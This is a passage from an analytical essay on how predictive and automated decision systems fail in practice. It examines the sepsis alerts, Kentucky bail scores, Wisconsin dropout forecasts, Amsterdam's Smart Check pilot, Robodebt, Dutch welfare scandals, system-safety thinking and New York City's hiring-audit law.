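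The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the test excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, the program had a usable score for about 70 and caught 60% of those, or about 42.

The researchers used a proxy for sepsis, counting a case only if the patient's organs were failing and a clinician had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not appear in the results, so nobody knows whether the program would have caught it. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, and that patient may count as a correctly predicted case. Wong and colleagues found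 that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the new version arrived, so this probably did not happen often. They did not set out to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### When the patients change

Distribution shift occurs when the people a model scores in use differ systematically from those it was built or tested on. The outcome may be more or less common, the mix of people may be different, or their records may relate differently to the outcome. The sepsis results show that these changes can have opposite effects.

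At MetroHealth, the program caught 60% of cases and correctly left 96% of the other patients alone. Suppose that it had done equally well at Michigan. Sepsis is more than twice as common there, so a larger share of the flagged patients would have had it:

(0.60 × 4.1) / (0.60 × 4.1 + 0.04 × 95.9) = 39%

The actual share was 13%. Michigan's patients were harder to tell apart, which outweighed the effect of the higher base rate. Wong and colleagues suggest that the program recognises sepsis better in people who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. Their Michigan patients came from a large centre for complex cases, where sepsis more often began after admission.

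Each health system had already retrained the model on its own past patients, so local retraining did not remove the differences. It may have reduced them, but the study cannot show by how much, because none of the four systems used the model without retraining. A hospital also cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

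A robustness proof covers small errors in a patient's record, so it does not protect a hospital against distribution shift, where every reading may be correct but different kinds of patients are arriving. Engineers could rerun a proof that depends on a population model, such as FairSquare's, but only after someone had noticed the change and described the new patients. Staff therefore have to keep comparing the program's scores with what happens to their own patients.

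### Kentucky's judges and their risk scores

Kentucky has given its judges some form of risk score since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, which had twelve yes-or-no questions. Judges saw only the risk band, not the score. A defendant who faced a new charge while another case was pending got 7 points. A prior misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified, settled local address added 2 points each, for a total of 13, the highest score in the moderate band. If the defendant also had no verified means of support, the total was 14 and the risk counted as high.

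A proof would add very little to a formula that anyone can check on paper. In June 2011, a new state law considerably changed the formula's effect on defendants without changing the formula. The law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

About 90% of cases fell into those two bands. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that judges set no money bail in 31% of these cases before the law, and that the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The comparison group was high-risk cases, which got no recommendation before or after the law and which judges treated much as before. Even after this large increase, judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases it applied to.

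The law did two things at once, because some judges may have ignored the risk levels until it required them to look. To separate the effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. This 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants with a score of 14. She then estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted the result to an increase of 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

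She thinks the recommendation worked because, if a released defendant commits a crime, the legislature that recommended release now shares the blame with the judge. The recommendation is a policy choice about which risks to accept, and two counties could attach opposite recommendations to the same verified score.

A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after risk scores were introduced. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, after most trials of such tools would have ended. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

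Judges also departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk, which is a case of selective adherence. This does not establish that the judges were prejudiced, because they also heard about the alleged incident, and two people with the same risk can face quite different accusations.

### Accurate dropout predictions in Wisconsin

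Schools are a useful comparison because they use risk scores to offer help and eventually learn whether nearly every student graduates. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a forecast of each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared almost a decade of these forecasts with what happened.

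The forecasts ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, down from an earlier estimate of 0.86. Some decline was to be expected because the state needs graduation results to train a model. Its forecasts for eighth-graders in 2020–21 relied on students who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier, so the system always lagged behind changes in the schools.

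Comparing the scores' accuracy across racial groups would have been a misleading test of fairness. Among students whose true chance of graduating was about 80%, white students had a score of around 0.35 and non-white students a score of around 0.6. The scores were therefore more accurate for non-white students. But a low score meant high priority, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped white students before equally vulnerable non-white students.

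Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped anyone. The state assigned the high-risk label when a student's score, plus a small margin for error, fell below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line are nearly identical apart from the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the line is probably an effect of the label. Comparing graduation rates between all high-risk and moderate-risk students would not isolate that effect. High-risk students graduate less often, but they were worse off to begin with, and this disadvantage influences both the label and the outcome, a problem known as confounding.

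They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. An effect of 5 points would be valuable, about as large as the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimate covers only students near the cutoff for that label, so it does not measure the system's effect on those at very high risk.

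If the label had no effect, the reason may be how schools used it. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave them no set guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help the students received. The data therefore cannot show whether schools did too little or gave help that did not work.

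Perdomo and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needed individual scores. A model that uses only facts about a student's school and district, such as size, budget and average income, predicts dropping out almost as well as one that also uses the student's grades and absences. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The state could have directed help to the worst-performing schools, which would have been cheaper and easier to explain to parents. The argument depends on help working equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helps students who are far behind their classmates, individual scores would be worth more. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

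If this was a failure, it was a failure of validation. The system predicted well which students would drop out, as the state had asked, but the state's aim was for more students to graduate. A school that already knows hundreds of its students are struggling may need teachers more than a ranked list.

### People the records leave out

In Wisconsin, a student who was labelled low-risk but dropped out still appears in the data as a mistake. A patient whose sepsis the alarm missed will usually appear too, if a clinician later treats it. Bail and hiring are different because a refusal prevents the outcome from occurring. In 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, so nobody can know whether he would have come to court if released. McKay points out that mistakes are visible only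 after lenient decisions, which may push judges and lenders towards harshness.

Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose that two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict one releases 60, of whom 6 miss a hearing, and the lenient one releases 80, of whom 12 do. If the lenient judge released the same kinds of people as the strict one plus 20 more, then 6 of those 20 missed a hearing, which gives an estimate of 30% for people like them whom the strict judge detained. This estimate depends on both judges ranking defendants in the same order, which is doubtful. In a large mid-Atlantic city with a risk score, misconduct rates among released defendants differed considerably between judges who released the same share.

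Employers face the same problem. Suppose a screening tool rejects 700 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires the other 300, and 240 of them (80%) do the job well. If 560 of the 700 rejected applicants (also 80%) would have done well, the tool is no better than choosing at random. The employer could estimate that number by hiring a small random sample of them, but it would have to be willing to go against the tool's recommendations.

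Vendors' secrecy makes this harder for outside researchers, who would need the scores, the employers' decisions and the later performance of the people hired. The vendor may hold the scores and the employers the rest, and neither has to share its data with outsiders. Even the auditors whom pymetrics invited to read its code did not study how well the people it recommended did their jobs.

Epic's model is proprietary too, but a hospital that uses it has the scores and the medical records, so it can test the model without the vendor's code. Wong and colleagues also reported Epic's internal results, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, although their source was an online meeting with two Epic employees. The independent results, 0.82 to 0.92, were broadly consistent with Epic's. Buyers of hiring tools seldom have a comparable way to check a vendor's claims.

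The published studies are also a poor guide to how often such systems fail. Researchers have more reason to examine a program when they suspect a problem, and journals probably prefer a finding of racial bias in a program that affects millions of people to a report that a hospital's software works. Vendors have the opposite incentive and may publish only their best results. These incentives do not make any individual finding false.

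By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version of Epic's sepsis tool, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. The 2026 study covered only four health systems, all of which have research staff who can carry out a validation. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and those hospitals may know the least about how many of their alerts are wrong.

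## Case reports and accident investigations

Reporters, courts and commissions of inquiry can find out who objected to a system, what its managers knew and why they carried on, because they can read internal documents and question the people involved. Statistics from thousands of patients or defendants rarely show these things, but an investigation usually covers only one system. Some of the most detailed cases concern welfare, including a careful project that Amsterdam abandoned after a pilot and a crude one that the Australian government ran for more than four years.

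### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends those that look suspicious to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home unannounced. An investigation may also delay the applicant's payments. More than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

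The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that staff can see what raised a particular score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postal codes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. Lighthouse is a newsroom that investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

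Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public list of government algorithms, describes what staff did after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, a second carried out the investigation, and a third made the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

In late 2021 the developers presented the model to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, including people on benefits. Openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's record of the project, reports that the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables, including age, after hearing the council's objections. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify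 processing every applicant's personal data in this way. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, and the city went ahead.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

Lighthouse obtained the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
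| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model was far more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order than a Dutch one. However, flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong. The first figure could support a claim that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the second a claim that it was biased against Dutch applicants.

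The city decided to equalise the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, so each group should face such investigations in proportion to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that rate mainly measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and reflected little of the burden on vulnerable groups. This reasoning is sensible for a system whose flags lead to home visits.

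Some honest applicants could still object to this choice, because the false positive share is a fraction of everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigating. The figures above imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch level of 13.70%. The model would then have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation (13.70 / 40.3), against 26% of the Dutch ones. The two groups would have equal false positive shares, but an honest applicant's risk of being flagged would still depend on their group.

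### Reweighting and the pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

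To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 Western applicants in the training data needed an investigation and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants did. If each of the 40 Western applicants who needed an investigation counts as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83, the two sets carry equal weight. For non-Western applicants, the weights are swapped, so those who needed an investigation count as 0.83 and the others as 1.25. The model is then less likely to raise the score for characteristics that happen to be common among non-Western applicants.

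On the old applications, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates widened, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Lighthouse Reports overstates the first of these trade-offs when it calls it mathematically guaranteed, because the theorems allow a more accurate model to narrow both gaps.

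In the summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number rose, and investigators found problems about as often as under the old process.

The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. One reason for the disagreement may be the lack of a good comparison. Lighthouse reports that the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers because the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes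 a human reviewing the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison had to rely on earlier applicants, who may have been different.

"Inconclusive" is also a reasonable description of a pilot of this size. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 threshold in the test pymetrics applies to its hiring models, so chance could explain it. If the model instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the same 22% gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

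### Faults in the model and objections to its purpose

The extra investigations probably came from the cut-off score. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", because they came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. The old process flagged only about 7% of the wider population. For a rough calculation, we can assume that the training cases were evenly split between the two labels and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a real problem among them. That score then multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If 7% of live applications need an investigation, the starting odds are 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075, and multiplying by 1.27 gives about 0.096. The model would therefore have sent some people to investigators when the probability of a problem was only about 9%.

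The 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows how many they should have flagged, so the 9% could be quite inaccurate. But Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been an easy fix.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement, and the developers had chosen the weights to suit past cases, so the weights may have overcorrected when different people applied. Chance may also have contributed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That work might well have fixed the cut-off, and perhaps also the bias between the groups the city was measuring.

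It would not have satisfied Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and recommended ending the project. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting this could leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by data about past behaviour at all, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

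Others thought stopping was the mistake. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on their biases but postponed it several times. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No method of choosing whom to investigate could meet that condition, including relying on caseworkers. It would have been fairer to test whether the model discriminated less than the caseworkers did, but the pilot doesn't seem to have been designed to do that.

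### The audit and the end date

Lighthouse's audit had unusually good access, but the reporters never saw individual applicants' data, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. The reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real records and sent back totals. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could in principle have sent false numbers, though it saw no sign of this. A more practical worry is that the city couldn't reproduce its own division of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The totals covered eight groupings, one at a time, so the reporters couldn't use them to test de Zwart's prediction about migrant women.

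Lighthouse Reports dates the end of the project to late November 2023 in its methodology but to autumn 2024 in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The earlier date is right. Groot Wassink announced the end of the pilot to the council in November 2023, and the council agreed to his decision on 17 April 2024. The city's record, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), dates from July 2024, so the project had ended before that autumn. The Algorithm Register gives an end date of September 2023, which fits the end of live use.

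### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with far simpler mathematics. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in 2022, traced it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services that became a budget measure in 2015. The scheme aimed to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which took a person's income for a longer period from tax office data, spread it evenly across that period, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

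Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student earned 1,500 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she claimed a benefit. Her tax record shows 19,500 dollars for the year, an average of 750 dollars over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden 750 dollars in every fortnight for which she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150 dollars a fortnight, the benefits office calculates an overpayment of 300 dollars a fortnight, or 3,900 dollars over 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

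An engineer could have proved that the software divided by 26 correctly for every record. But the domain assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight was false, and especially likely to be so for benefit claimants, since many of them move in and out of work. Comparing the averages with a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the problem, so technical testing in a broad sense could have caught it.

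Formal methods might also have helped with the law. The commission found that the scheme, as used, did not produce accurate results or comply with the rules for calculating income. A team that translated those rules into code article by article, as Catala's developers recommend, would have struggled to find a rule that allowed the averaging.

But the problem had already come to officials' attention. Bureaucrats ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to hearing evidence reported by The New Daily (2023). The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. A proof or a test gives managers information, and here they already had information that should have stopped them.

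The Federal Court did not rule the scheme unlawful until 2019, and the government agreed to a settlement of 1.2 billion Australian dollars the next year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. A person who received a notice in 2016 about a job in 2010 would have needed payslips almost six years old to show which fortnights she had worked. If she succeeded, that would have cancelled one debt, but the same calculation went on producing others.

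In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". A sealed chapter of the commission's report recommends referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). SBS reports that the commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended raising welfare payments instead.

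### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious in large part because of a national scandal that became public in 2019. Over six years, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations left families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned.

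Officials used a machine learning model as one of their methods for selecting parents for investigation, but the extent of its role is unclear, according to the methodology of Lighthouse Reports' earlier investigation into the city of Rotterdam. This account is a better guide than the common description of the case as an algorithm scandal, or Lighthouse Reports' later statement that an algorithm played a leading role. A risk model can direct suspicion at the wrong families, and the Dutch data protection authority criticised this one for using income and nationality. But a high score led to debt only when officials treated suspicion as fraud and demanded money.

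A test for nationality bias, like the ones Amsterdam ran, could have caught the problem the data protection authority complained about. Suppose the test had led to a model that selected Dutch and migrant parents at equal rates. If officials had still accused innocent parents after each selection, just as many families might have fallen into debt, though spread differently across the population.

Rotterdam's welfare model shows how management can make a technical safeguard useless by not using it. From 2017 to 2021, the model ranked the city's 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 inputs, including language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The code included a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age or district too often, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports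 that it had not used the script. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection, so if random checks found violations in 10 of 100 cases, the model would find them in 15. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, saying that internal assessments had found bias the city could not remove.

### Hazards and control structures

Engineers who study industrial accidents have long examined the organisation that runs a machine as well as the machine itself. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of this field, defines system safety as managing hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies her ideas to AI.

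The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes people want to prevent, such as a family losing money it is entitled to. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss but has not done so yet. In a welfare office, one hazard would be a debt notice that is ready to go out although nobody has confirmed the debt. The office can remove that hazard by preventing software from issuing notices by itself, or it can add checks that catch unconfirmed debts in time.

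The analyst then maps the control structure, meaning who can restrain whom and what information they need to do it. A simplified version for a scheme like Robodebt might look like this.

| Who | What they control | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Whether the scheme runs | Legal advice, court rulings, numbers of wrong debts |
| Department | How debts are calculated | How averaged income compares with payslips |
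| Software | Which notices go out | Correct tax and benefit records |
| Claimant | Whether to dispute the debt | How the office reached the figure |

Only the third row describes code. A verifier could prove that the software sent exactly the notices its rules required, but the scheme would still be dangerous if legal advice never changed a decision in the first two rows.

Kroll and colleagues (2026) cite Chernobyl as an accident without component failure. Operators insisted that they had followed the established safety procedures, and investigators found no specific component that had failed. The reactor's control rods had changed slightly without adequate records, and it was run in ways its designers had not intended. The disaster arose from how the parts interacted under these conditions. Robodebt was similar on a smaller scale, because the software averaged income exactly as officials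 wanted. So was the American healthcare program that predicted costs accurately and thereby ranked Black patients too low.

Two of the best-known cases in the literature are less clear-cut. The first is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues use it to show how overconfidence in a design led operators and regulators to discount one incident after another. But its software also contained errors, which better verification might have found before anyone was hurt. The organisational failure was that people kept treating patients with the machine after the first reports.

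Boeing argued to regulators that the 737 MAX-8's new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. This is a dangerous example of the portability trap, because Boeing used evidence from one setting in place of a test in another. Kroll and colleagues present the case mainly as an example of bad incentives, and do not claim that every part worked perfectly.

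The reports also describe how organisations ignore bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. This closely resembles the ignored legal advice on Robodebt. In Amsterdam, by contrast, staff had known from the start that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, and the bad results reached an alderman who had the power to stop it.

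Large internet companies make this kind of commitment explicit with an error budget. A company might decide that a service may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that time, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Kroll and colleagues stress that this works because leaders commit to the rule before there is pressure to launch, and because the rule is deliberately hard to override. A benefits office could similarly stop issuing debts automatically once a fixed share turn out to be wrong. It would have to check a random sample of debts to estimate that share, because many people pay without objecting.

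### Reliability and safety

Dobbe's paper is a reply to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 96 experts contributed. He objects to its glossary, which defines a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as interfaces and filters, and safety as avoiding harmful outputs. That definition of a system leaves out the people who use it, so training, work instructions and bans do not count as changes to it. He credits the report with acknowledging system safety as an approach and with discussing competitive pressure and what companies withhold from governments, but criticizes its mainly technical treatment of risk reduction.

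He mainly argues that experts confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is a property of a component, and he argues that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition program that never makes a mistake can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aircraft fly safely because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

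The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second needs a qualification. An unreliable forecast is tolerable only if the measurements and the pilots reliably make up for it. The student in the Robodebt example had no such backup. An office that buys an unreliable model must back it with something dependable, and if that is a caseworker, the office must show that the caseworker catches the errors.

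Dobbe also argues that no general-purpose AI system can be called safe in isolation, because safety requirements come from the setting and only then translate into requirements for the model. Zave and Jackson similarly hold that a specification has to be derived from requirements about the world. Dobbe suggests that simpler models may often serve critical settings better. Smart Check gives a mild reason for caution. It was a simple model by current standards, and its simplicity helped outsiders understand its faults but did not prevent them.

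System safety also changes who gets the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged an applicant and the first employee had passed the flag on to investigators with little scrutiny, the city could have blamed that employee, even though the cut-off was producing far more flags than planned.

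### The case for technical assurance

Writers on system safety often cite aviation as a model, but it is also among the industries that take technical assurance most seriously. The industry was using formal verification by 2016. Kroll and colleagues observe that developers carefully trace requirements through to the finished software only where regulation is strict, as in flight control and medical devices. Investigators can reconstruct a crash because engineers put recorders on aircraft. Nobody has separated how much of aviation's safety comes from this technical work and how much from training, reporting and regulation, and the two probably depend on each other.

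The 737 MAX accidents can even be used to argue for more technical assurance. Business pressure had weakened the safety process before they happened, so they are poor evidence against the process itself. The same is true of Rotterdam's unused script.

Some large failures also had ordinary technical causes. In 2024, a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers in many countries and disrupted transport and finance. Kroll and colleagues cite it to show how one component can bring down everything connected to it. A defender of verification would answer that checking the format of each update would have prevented the crash. Kroll and colleagues also mention a fault in how an Intel chip divided numbers, which complete testing would have revealed.

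Kroll and colleagues accept that verifying components is necessary, so they disagree with the defenders mainly about what to work on next. For Robodebt, the next step should have been work by lawyers. For Smart Check, working on the cut-off score would have been more useful than spending the same time on another consultation, though it would not have answered the Participation Council's objections.

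### Cases chosen because they failed

Royal commissions investigate benefits systems that have gone wrong, so their reports leave out the ones that work. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that earlier reporting, including its own, concentrated on the worst uses of these systems and so avoided harder questions about when a government should use them. A reader who knows only Robodebt, Rotterdam and the childcare scandal will overestimate how often such systems fail this badly. Correcting that impression requires a count of all the systems in use as well as a count of the failures.

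Selection also makes it difficult to identify causes. Suppose investigators study ten scandals and find that managers had ignored warnings in eight. This would be weak evidence that ignoring warnings causes scandals if managers had also ignored them in 80 of 100 projects that caused no scandal. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush and hostility to bad news, exist widely in the information technology sector. If so, most organisations that have them have not had a disaster, at least so far. Investigators of a single accident can still establish that heeding a particular warning would have prevented it, because they can trace what would have happened next, but they cannot say how much safer organisations become in general when managers listen.

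Hindsight adds to the problem. After a crash, the memo that predicted it is easy to find, while the many memos that predicted accidents that never happened stay in the files. Managers who acted on every memo would have stopped many useful projects.

Amsterdam is a better case than most in this respect, because Lighthouse chose the project before anyone knew whether it would fail. Lighthouse asked for the documents in January 2023, before the pilot, when the city was confident that its model was fair. It is still only one project, in a city that was unusually willing to share its files.

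Records of near misses would help because they include cases where someone caught the problem in time. Aviation and medicine have reporting systems that protect people who come forward. Public registers of government algorithms could at least supply the missing count of systems, if officials kept them up to date. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate and fairer to almost every group than the existing process.

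## Evidence on audits, human review, appeal and bans

A law that requires an audit is also a kind of specification. An employer can meet it without making applicants any better off, just as the coin-tossing recruiter passes the four-fifths rule. The question of what a proof establishes about people therefore also applies to audits, human review, appeals and bans. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on whether organisations carry out these safeguards, but much less on whether the safeguards reduce harm to applicants, patients or defendants.

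### New York City's impact ratio

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to report impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. The auditor must report them by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the pymetrics audit left out. In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%). The ratio for Native American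 women is 0.789, the only one in the example below four fifths. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may omit this ratio because the group makes up less than 2% of the applicants, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. Such small numbers are a poor basis for conclusions, but excluding them gives the smallest groups the least protection.

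When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison may be of little use to an applicant if the employer interviews only the top tenth. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and 4 women. The published ratio is 1, while the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

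The law also sets no minimum ratio. In the rule's second example, for a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio does not cover age or disability, and it does not show whether the scores predict good work. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that such methods can measure how many more men than women a program selects, but cannot determine whether the difference is justified.

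### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell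 whether the employer has broken the law. One employer reported a change in practice, saying that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

An employer may also have good financial reasons not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost more. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

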